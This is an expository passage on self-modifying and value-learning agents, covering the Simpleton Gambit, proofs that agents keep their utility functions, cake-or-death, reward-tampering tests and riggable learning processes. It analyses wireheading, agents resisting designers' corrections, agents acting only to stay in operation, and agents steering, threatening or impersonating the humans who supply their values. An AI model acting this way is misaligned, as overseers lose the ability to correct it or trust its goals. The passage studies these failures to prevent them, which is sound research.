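The oblivious and foresighted agents have the same goal and differ only in what they predict. The foresighted agent has to calculate backwards. It works out what it would choose in every situation at the last step under its last utility function, then what it would choose one step earlier under the function before that, given those later choices, and so on back to the present. The commenter compared this to a game between agents, one for each possible utility function. After several corrections to the formula, Heinisch replied that the result was no longer really AIXI, but that she liked it.

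### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a test for agents that can rewrite themselves. The test offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton, which takes the same default action at every later step.

Suppose the robot scores 1 when the lamp is lit and expects an average of 0.6 a step from tending it, with $\gamma=0.9$. Accepting the offer uses up the present step, in which the lamp is out. It also installs "1 whatever happens" and leaves the robot waiting for ever, so the lamp stays out. Each agent values the two options as follows:

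| Agent | Refuse | Accept | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 6 | 5.4 | Refuses |
| Running-score | 6 | 9 | Accepts |
| Hindsight | 6 | 10 | Accepts |
| Foresighted | 6 | 0 | Refuses |

The running-score agent gives up 0.6 now and gains 0.4 at every later step. If its life had only two steps left, it would refuse, because refusing is worth 1.14 and accepting only 0.9. With three steps left it accepts, because accepting is worth 1.71 and refusing about 1.63. Heinisch's general condition is the same comparison, in which this agent accepts if its loss, measured by the present function, is smaller than its later gain from having maximal utility. The hindsight agent accepts however short its life is, because the new function also assigns maximal utility to the step in which it accepted.

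The oblivious agent refuses for a poor reason. It expects to go on tending the lamp after accepting, so it refuses only to avoid losing a step. If relighting the lamp also made the change, so that accepting took no extra step, both options would be worth 6 and the agent might accept, after which the lamp would go out and stay out.

Setting the score to 0 at every step after the robot accepts doesn't affect the running-score agent, although the same penalty worked against the photograph. As Everitt and colleagues note, penalties from the original function no longer apply once a new function has replaced it. The designer could still impose a penalty during the step in which the robot accepts, but it would have to exceed 3 points here, and 39 points at $\gamma=0.99$.

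The running-score and hindsight agents accept the offer, but the foresighted agent refuses, even though it also maximises expected utility. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* says that a utility-maximising agent would accept because the offer brings the highest possible utility, which is not true of the foresighted agent here. That agent would accept if its function were "the latest reward" and the offer were a reward of 1 at every later step, because that outcome scores highly under its current function. So the foresighted rule preserves whatever function the agent starts with, even one that is only reward. The LessWrong article also warns that if the offer is not genuine, an agent that accepts by mistake ends up with a very low payoff and can't act to improve it.

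### A game of two moves

Heinisch originally preferred the running-score agent and invited readers to find its flaws. One commenter replied that it would try to acquire utility functions that are easy to satisfy, and she agreed that it probably would, depending on how many steps remained. The commenter also proposed a game to test what the oblivious agent would do. The agent chooses A or B twice, and between the two choices a program predictably swaps the values of AA and AB in the agent's memory.

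| Moves | Original value | Value after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses its second move using the swapped function. After A it chooses B, since AB is now worth 10, and after B it also chooses B, since 1 is better than 0. The first move is therefore a choice between AB and BB, which are worth −1 and 1 under the original function. The foresighted agent opens with B and gets 1. The oblivious agent opens with A because it expects to play A again and get 10, but it ends with −1.

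If the payoff comes only at the end of the game, the running-score and hindsight agents also play A and then B. They expect this and count it as a success worth 10, because they score the outcome with the new function.

Foresight can help the agent even when the swap is uncertain. If the swap happens with probability $p$, opening with A is worth $10(1-p)-p=10-11p$ by the original values, while opening with B is worth 1 either way. The foresighted agent therefore opens with B once $p$ exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. When the swap is certain, blocking the program would let the agent play AA for 10 instead of getting 1, so it would give up as many as 9 points to block it. It would give up just as much if the program were a correction from its designer.

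Heinisch assumed that AIXI would behave like the oblivious agent here, because its model of the world cannot include the agent itself. She thought that after many observations a computable approximation would "maybe" come to include a simplified model of its own behaviour.

Another commenter objects that none of these rules can matter, because any physical machine selects its behaviour by computing some measure and so will always alter that measure if it can and understands that it can. This overlooks that a foresighted agent applies its current function to the futures it predicts, and only then acts. It has already made the choice by the time its action could overwrite the function, and a high number written there later adds nothing to the current calculation. The objection is stronger against a system that learns by trial and error from the numbers its measure produces, because a tampered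 number would then reinforce the tampering. The commenter expected practical systems to learn this way.

### Proofs that the agent keeps its function

Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, under certain assumptions. In his model, a policy $\pi$ chooses both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will take over at the next step. Its value is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao).$$

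This is the foresighted rule, because the formula uses the same $u$ throughout while the successor $\pi'$ determines the later actions. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that always chooses the most valuable pair of action and successor. By Hibbard's proposition, $\pi^*$ always chooses itself as its successor.

The proof is by contradiction. If another successor were strictly better, it would have to choose a more valuable pair than $\pi^*$ does after at least one observation. But $\pi^*$ chooses the most valuable pair after every history, so no such successor exists.

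The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the agent changes policy only for a strict gain, which Hibbard considers reasonable because a change without gain would waste effort. Another is that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Otherwise, another agent might agree to a trade only after seeing that the program had been rewritten to guarantee payment, which could make the rewrite worthwhile.

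Third, the discount factor must be constant. Suppose instead that the agent gives a weight of 1 to a score now, 0.5 to a score one step ahead and 0.4 to a score two steps ahead. It can have 1 point at step 2 or 1.5 points at step 3. At step 1 it prefers to wait for the 1.5 points, which are worth 0.6 to it, while the single point is worth 0.5. At step 2 it would take the single point, which is then worth 1, over the 1.5 points, which are worth 0.75. At step 1 it therefore gains by installing a successor that will wait.

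Hibbard's result still allows the agent to improve its beliefs. The agent learns them from its interaction history, but it evaluates a new utility function by using its current one to judge the future consequences of the change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out a weakness in this guarantee. Hibbard shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of an agent that ignores the effects of modification. Such an agent has other policies that look equally good to it but could ruin it. A designer therefore needs to know that every optimal policy is safe.

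In their model, each action includes a choice of the next policy or utility function, and the agent can install almost anything at any step. Real agents have fewer opportunities, so a proof that this agent declines to use them covers weaker agents too. The model allows three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Which function scores the future | Who chooses later actions, in its plans | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
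| Hedonistic | The future one | Either the present or the future policy | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present policy | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The future policy | Resisting correction |

These are close to Heinisch's running-score agent, her oblivious agent and the commenter's foresighted agent. One difference is that the hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it has just installed, so installing an easily satisfied function raises its score immediately. Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent achieves its maximum value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by installing, at every step, a function that always returns 1. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in a self-modification.

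Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. The hedonistic agent types the command and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down, but in the worst case, its only goal is to stay in operation, and it could be hard to stop. Ring and Orseau similarly concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward agent with a delusion box acts only to preserve its code if the environment can overwrite that code.

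The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because a successor that is satisfied with any position would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every later policy it leads to chooses actions that are equally good by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. An optimal policy never installs a successor that would act worse after some possible percept, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability and such a successor would therefore lower the expected score.

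Under the theorem, the agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The utility function needs no clause against self-modification, which would be hard to write without also forbidding useful changes. Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because they measure performance by the same quantity that the agent maximises. The theorem mainly shows that every successor along the way also maximises that quantity.

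The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that should never arise, and a hardware fault could cause one of those situations. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each action will do to its own code, and that its modifications don't affect its percepts. It doesn't protect the function's inputs, so the chess agent might still hack the program that reports wins.

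### Accidents and corrections

An agent that never changes its utility function is a problem if the designer made a mistake in that function. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents in their 2016 paper. Such an agent resists correction because the corrected agent would pursue something else. For the same reason, if its function is meant to change as it learns, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score.

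The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues looks at this conflict in a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward at each step is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. The user wants diamonds, but the function at first rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both $\theta$ values. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both to $+1$ and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

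The proposed remedy is to score plans with the current reward function, an idea that goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program. At step $k$, the agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. This removes the incentive to flip the numbers, but the agent's response to the user depends on how it predicts its later actions.

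If the agent accounts for the coming change, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would guide all its later actions, as the oblivious agent does, it has no reason to avoid the user and accepts the correction if its route happens to pass that square. The 2016 paper treated this indifference as a defect because the agent might damage itself, but here it lets the user correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

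The oblivious design has other drawbacks. The agent may spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, have to push them out again. It also doesn't try to keep later goals achievable. While only rocks count, it loses nothing by pushing a diamond into a corner, and since it can't pull, it can never get the diamond back. If one of the squares that flip the numbers lay on its shortest route, the agent would have no reason to avoid the square.

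Both designs also require the reward function to meet two conditions. First, it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward for a state must not depend on which function is in force when the state occurs. The agent that anticipates changes also needs the function to reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, that agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

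The design an agent follows may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two common algorithms that learn the value of each action. SARSA updates its estimates using the action it takes next, and some versions may naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning uses the action it currently estimates to be best, even if it takes a different one, and may naturally ignore later changes.

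Neither design prevents changes that the agent doesn't choose. Hibbard concedes that an agent may make a mistake, or fail to stop other agents from corrupting its implementation. A realistic agent at least has a reason to guard against such corruption, but it can't do so if it doesn't foresee the danger.

An agent could reduce its own mistakes by requiring a proof before each change it makes to itself, as the Gödel machine does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, find that the rules of proof for such an agent are hard to choose. If the rules let the agent reason too freely about itself, they become inconsistent, and it may approve obviously bad changes. If they are too weak, it can't approve even obviously good ones. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its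 own consistency, so the agent may be unable to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

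## Learning the utility function from the history

An agent that protects its utility function from change also preserves any mistakes the designer made in it. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent whose designer writes a rule for judging from the history which utility function is probably right, instead of writing the function itself. The agent uses this fixed rule to update its beliefs about the function as evidence comes in.

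### A pool of candidate functions

Dewey begins with an agent that has a given utility function $U$ over complete histories of $m$ steps, much like Heinisch's version of AIXI. At step $k$, it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_{1:m}}P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<k}a)\,U(h_{1:m}).$$

Dewey's value learner plans in the same way but replaces $U$ with "a pool of possible utility functions", a phrase that the Alignment Forum's article *value learning* quotes:

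$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h_{1:m}}P_1(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<k}a)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h_{1:m})\,U(h_{1:m}).$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that the action leads to a given history, and $P_2$ is the probability that a candidate is the right function if that history occurs.

The inner sum can depend on the whole history even if every candidate depends only on the last percept. Suppose the robot's owner says on the first day whether the lamp should be lit or out, and never mentions it again. One candidate scores 1 if the last report is "bright", and the other scores 1 if it is "dark". Two histories may agree for the last million steps and still get different scores because the first instruction was different, so no fixed number of recent steps is enough to compute the sum.

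$P_2$ is the probability that the agent would assign at the end of the history, which may differ from the one it assigns now. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* shows why this matters with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. In the example, both are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone evaluates plans with its present probabilities, any delivery is worth 0.5, so finding out would lower its score to 0.4. If it uses the probabilities it will have after finding out, the delivery is worth 1 and the whole plan is worth 0.9.

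The post also points out that the inner sum is itself a utility function of the history,

$$\bar U(h)=\sum_U P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

so the value learner behaves exactly like an agent that was given $\bar U$. Learning adds no behaviour that a fixed function couldn't produce. It changes the designer's job, which is now to choose the candidates and say what counts as evidence for each. The agent can't overwrite $P_2$ in this model, because $P_2$ is part of the definition and not something stored in the world. But the agent's actions do help to determine $h$.

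Approximations can also cause problems. According to the post, an agent that plans only $N$ steps ahead will want its next self to plan $N-1$ steps ahead, so that both care about the same period.

Dewey's agent has a last step. If an agent runs forever, averaging the candidate utility functions can create a problem that none of them has individually. Wyeth and Hutter show that any continuous utility function has a best policy. Suppose one candidate is the discounted count of "bright" reports and the other is the discounted count of "dark" reports, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both are continuous, but their average need not be, because the weights depend on what the owner says. After a thousand steps with the lamp lit and no instructions, the robot's score could still end up near 0 or near 1. If the owner becomes ever more likely to answer "lit" the longer the robot waits to ask, with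 the probability approaching 1, there is always a later time at which asking would score higher, but a robot that never asks scores only 1/2, so no policy is best.

### Cake or death

That robot delays its question because a delay makes the convenient answer more likely. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this behaviour with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can ask which one is correct before it acts, and it will fully accept the answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because that has an expected utility of 1.5, while baking a cake has an expected utility of 0.5.

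| Situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, outcomes scored by present probabilities | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, outcomes scored by probabilities after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| The agent knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it can make three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 |

The first row repeats the drone's mistake, and the second corrects it. In the third row, the agent uses the corrected rule but still refuses to ask. It has worked out the answer, but its values stay evenly split until it hears it. If it asked, it would then care only about cakes, and it can make only one. In the fourth row, the agent expects the convenient answer, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear it.

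Armstrong lists ways in which a capable agent could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. People often approve of pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person but not of pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that learns from examples could steer the answer by choosing which case to present. In extreme cases it could threaten the person, or take over the channel and answer itself. This would be like taking control of Bob's button, except that the agent would be selecting a utility function instead of giving itself a reward.

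Armstrong's remedy extends to values the rule about average beliefs that made forged reports worthless. No action may change the expected probability that a candidate $u$ is right:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is right})\mid a\big]=P(u\text{ is right})\quad\text{for every }u\text{ and }a.$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, because asking may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the average stays at 0.5.

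The condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. Without further information, its expected utility is 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right value is the one that is harder to satisfy, its expected utility falls to 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the message leaves cakes and deaths equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, including the fact that cakes are easy to make.

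### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use a version of this condition to restrict the agent's actions. Their agent receives rewards but treats them as evidence about a utility function over states of the world, so it has Hibbard's kind of goal without anyone specifying it.

An action $a$ leads to a state $s$, which includes both the world and the agent's sensor. In a chess example, a judge with the utility function $u^*$ evaluates the state and gives an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives only $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes how the sensor changes the reward. An intact sensor passes the reward on unchanged, but a rigged one might always return 1.

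The agent has two belief distributions. $B(s\mid a)$ and $B(r\mid s)$ predict the state and the reward that will actually arrive, including any effect of tampering. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the judge's function. When a reward arrives, the agent reads it as though the sensor were intact. It discards every candidate for which $u(s)\neq r$ and rescales the rest:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)},\qquad C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u}C(u)\,[u(s)=r],$$

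where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the expected utility under these updated beliefs:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

This is a value learner in Dewey's sense, and without further restriction it is exactly a reward-maximiser. Every candidate that survives the reward $r$ has $u(s)=r$, so their average is $r$ too, and

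$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r.$$

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the collapse with two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The true one has initial probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other has initial probability 1/3 and assigns +1 to losing. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the second candidate is consistent with that report, so its probability rises to 1. The agent therefore prefers losing, now worth 1, to the neutral position, worth 0.

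### The consistency condition

The two distributions differ on the rigged sensor. In the losing position, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3, the probability that the judge likes the agent to lose. Everitt and Hutter use this difference to detect tampering. They assume that $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ in every state where the sensor is intact, and they permit an action only if this equation holds for every reward in every state the action might lead to.

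For permitted actions, $C(r\mid s)$ can therefore replace $B(r\mid s)$ in the average over rewards. It then cancels, so the expected belief about each candidate equals the prior:

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r\,[u(s)=r]=C(u).$$

Substituting this into the value gives their main theorem. For the restricted agent,

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the report. In the example, losing is now worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

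The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking a refrigerator for milk. You should conclude that there is milk from seeing it, not from deciding to look. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The theorem assumes that the agent takes one action and receives one reward, that it has at least one permitted action, and that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is intact. The sets of states, rewards and candidates must be finite or countable, and rewards must be bounded if there are infinitely many. To show that the agent also learns the right function, Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The design is attractive because nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. A penalty for hanging the photograph failed because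 it depended on such a list.

The theorem removes an incentive to tamper, but an agent can also tamper without one. Everitt and Hutter claim that two kinds of rigged sensor pass the test in the chess example, one that always reports 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. Both pass in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway, but their own definition excludes both in the losing position. There, the swapped sensor reports 1 with probability 2/3, while $C$ assigns that report a probability of 1/3. If the two candidates were equally likely, the swap would pass, and the agent would learn the opposite of what the judge wanted.

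### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation. Each of its 20 states combined one of five inner states with one of four sensors: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent acted by choosing which state to enter.

The ordinary reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent first inferred $C(u)$ from its reward predictions in two states that the experimenters had marked as honest. This amounts to solving linear equations, because the predicted probability of each reward in an honest state must equal the total probability of the candidate utility functions that assign that reward to the state. The agent recovered $C(u)$ to high precision, and under most parameter settings its permitted actions led only to states with an intact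 sensor.

This confirms that the algebra works, but the experimenters gave the agent much of what a designer would lack: a correct model of how each sensor distorts rewards, a finite list of candidates and two honest states. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a designer who could model every distortion correctly could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly, which would probably solve the problem without the test. They think it is more feasible to find a few trustworthy states and derive $C(u)$ from those. They leave open what happens if no prior over the chosen candidates matches the agent's predictions exactly.

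Extending the result to many steps is also an open problem. Using the latest estimate of the utility function at each step would bring back the realistic agent's reason to avoid learning.

### Asking a parent for career advice

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on it, and distinguishes two ways this learning can go wrong. In its model, a reward function $R$ assigns a number to a complete history, so it is a lifetime utility. A learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function after each complete history $h$. Its expected reward function is $e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$.

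The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $g$, the sum

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid g,\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent then can't change which reward function it will learn on average. Otherwise the process is riggable.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment and the history serves only as evidence about that fact. Formally, each environment $\mu$ must have a fixed distribution $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

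$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because no policy changes the agent's average belief about which environment it is in.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so it gives a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, while being a doctor gives a reward of 1 by the doctor's standard. The same learning rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

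| The child's belief about the answers | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals which world the child lives in. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and follows the mother's answer to get a reward of 10.

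For the middle row, consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banker is right. This world is still possible at that point, so banker must be right in it. The same reasoning applies to a child who hears "doctor" from the father, so doctor must be right in it too. They can't both be right, so no fact about the world settles which career is right, although the child expects each with probability 1/2 whichever parent it asks.

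Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point whatever the right career is. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better under either reward function. Every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions, but an unriggable process never does.

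An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse what it learns. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can press a switch that makes it want the other side to win instead. Its probability of ending up wanting white to win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch. The stronger form of Armstrong's 2015 condition would rule this out, because once the coin has landed heads, the switch changes what the agent will want. The swapped sensor in Everitt and Hutter's model has the same problem when the candidates are equally likely. Their single-step theorem can't show that an agent would leave the sensor alone, because the benefit of swapping it comes from what the agent does after learning.

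Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of environments can be enlarged. The example of the coin-flipping parents doesn't require a larger set, but the reward functions become strange. Where both parents would say "banker", the right function can be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Where they disagree, it is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. Averaging over the worlds that fit any single answer then gives the ordinary banker's or doctor's reward. The child behaves as before, so calling the process uninfluenceable doesn't make its goal more sensible.

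### What the mother would have said

Armstrong and colleagues repair any learning process by asking what the agent would have learned if it had behaved differently. In their example, an agent must maximise the reward function on a note that somebody will put in an envelope an hour from now, but the agent can forge the note. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, forging the note is useless, because a forgery gives the agent no information about what would otherwise have been there.

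To apply this, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$. In each environment, the right reward function is the one that the original process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

This depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

The experiment places the child on a four-by-three grid. Money is one step north of the child, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that has asked neither parent uses the average of the two reward functions. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the answer she would give determines the counterfactual agent's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning. In the table, the true value is the reward by the mother's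 standard.

| The parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its true value | Counterfactual agent | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
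| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but must walk over to hear it, because only her actual answer changes its goal. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both.

The second row is the strongest evidence for the repair, because the parents agree and so nobody can dispute which answer is correct. The third row is weaker evidence, because its result depends on whose answer the experimenters count as correct. They count the mother's because the default policy visits her, so the standard agent does badly. If they had counted the father's, the standard agent would have done well and the counterfactual agent would have been misled.

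The choice of default policy therefore matters a great deal. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with their work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter (2018) add that the agent can't request a particular piece of information. It can learn that information only if the default policy would have come across it. They suggest a knowledge-seeking policy as the default. The agent also needs to simulate a second stream of evidence, which takes extra computation.

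*value learners and wireheading* proposes a similar repair, in which the agent predicts changes to its goal with a model that leaves out the influence of its own actions. The post's author finds it odd to judge a plan by pretending that some of its effects don't exist, but thinks this resembles how people reason about moral information. The author suggests checking a design by imagining a button that rewrites human brains and asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing it.

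Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process humans can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### Corrupted evidence and wrong priors

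The 2018 report covers agents that learn from data more varied than a reward number, such as demonstrations or stated preferences. A separate component, the reward predictor, turns the data into a reward function. In one hypothetical example, a city's AI learns what residents want from a web form, discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon uses it to approve all its own actions, including filling in the form.

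The danger is greatest if the predictor treats its data as correct and the agent can foresee this. Everitt and Hutter describe a predictor that looks up rewards in a table of past data. If the true reward is always below 1/2 and $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that doesn't tamper with the table scores less than 5 in total, while one that keeps inserting "this history is worth 1" scores 10.

They prove that this direct incentive disappears if the agent uses the same Bayesian beliefs to plan and to interpret the data, because it then can't expect its own opinion to shift in a chosen direction. They call the setup of the proof "somewhat contrived", since it compares policies that act identically and differ only in their data. A design with a separate predictor can instead use a test like the one from 2016, which permits a policy only if the predictor's expected future belief equals its present belief.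 But every policy may fail this test if the agent already knows what the predictor will learn, as the child knows what the mother will say.

An agent with no incentive to corrupt its data may still believe data that are already corrupt. Suppose that whenever the photograph covers the robot's lens, the owner's reward button sticks and sends a 1. The robot may conclude either that the owner likes photographs or that the button is stuck. Both explanations predict the same rewards, so no number of further rewards will change the odds between them, and the robot's choice depends on its prior. Suppose also that relighting the lamp works only four times in ten. If the robot starts with equal odds, it values the photograph at 0.5 a step and hangs it. If it starts at nine to one in favour of the stuck button, it values the photograph at 0.1 a step and tends the lamp.

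Everitt and Hutter's main remedy is what they call decoupled data, which tell the agent about situations other than its current one. For example, the owner could write a note, before anybody touches the button, that a photograph over the lens is worth nothing. The robot can compare such notes with each other and with its rewards. Everitt and Hutter cite earlier work by Everitt and others to state that rich enough decoupled data allow an agent to infer the true utility function even if some of the data are corrupt. The same work includes a world in which learning from a human's actions fails to prevent corruption. How rich the data must be is an open question.

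Past rewards can also be ambiguous when all of them were accurate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI may come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism and reason about tampering with it, even if it had no chance to tamper during training. The paper compares this to training a bear cub with fish, which may stop working once the grown bear understands its own strength. In the 2016 model, the pool of candidates may contain both the judge's function $u^*(s)$ and the function $d_s(u^*(s))$, which values whatever the sensor reports. The two agree whenever the sensor is intact, so accurate rewards never change the odds between them. A single false report rules out the judge's function and leaves the other. The designer can avoid this by admitting only candidates that ignore the state of the sensor, but has to know which part of the agent's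 model represents the sensor.

Other errors in the prior are harder to notice. If the pool leaves out the right function, the agent cannot learn it from any amount of evidence. For example, the owner may want the lamp lit only when somebody is at home, while every function in the pool assigns the highest utility to keeping it always lit or always out. The 2018 report describes a similar failure, in which a reward predictor with too few parameters remains a poor approximation however much data it receives.

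A prior can also discourage the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how this can happen with beliefs about environments. Under a "dogmatic" prior, AIXI is nearly sure that it will never get reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy does tolerably well, AIXI follows it forever and never discovers its mistake. A value learner could have the same trouble with beliefs about utility functions. Suppose the robot's prior assigns probability 0.9 to utility functions that give 0 to any history in which it questions its owner. Asking whether the owner wants the lamp lit then has an expected utility of at most 0.1, while guessing has an expected utility of 0.5, so the robot guesses and never asks.
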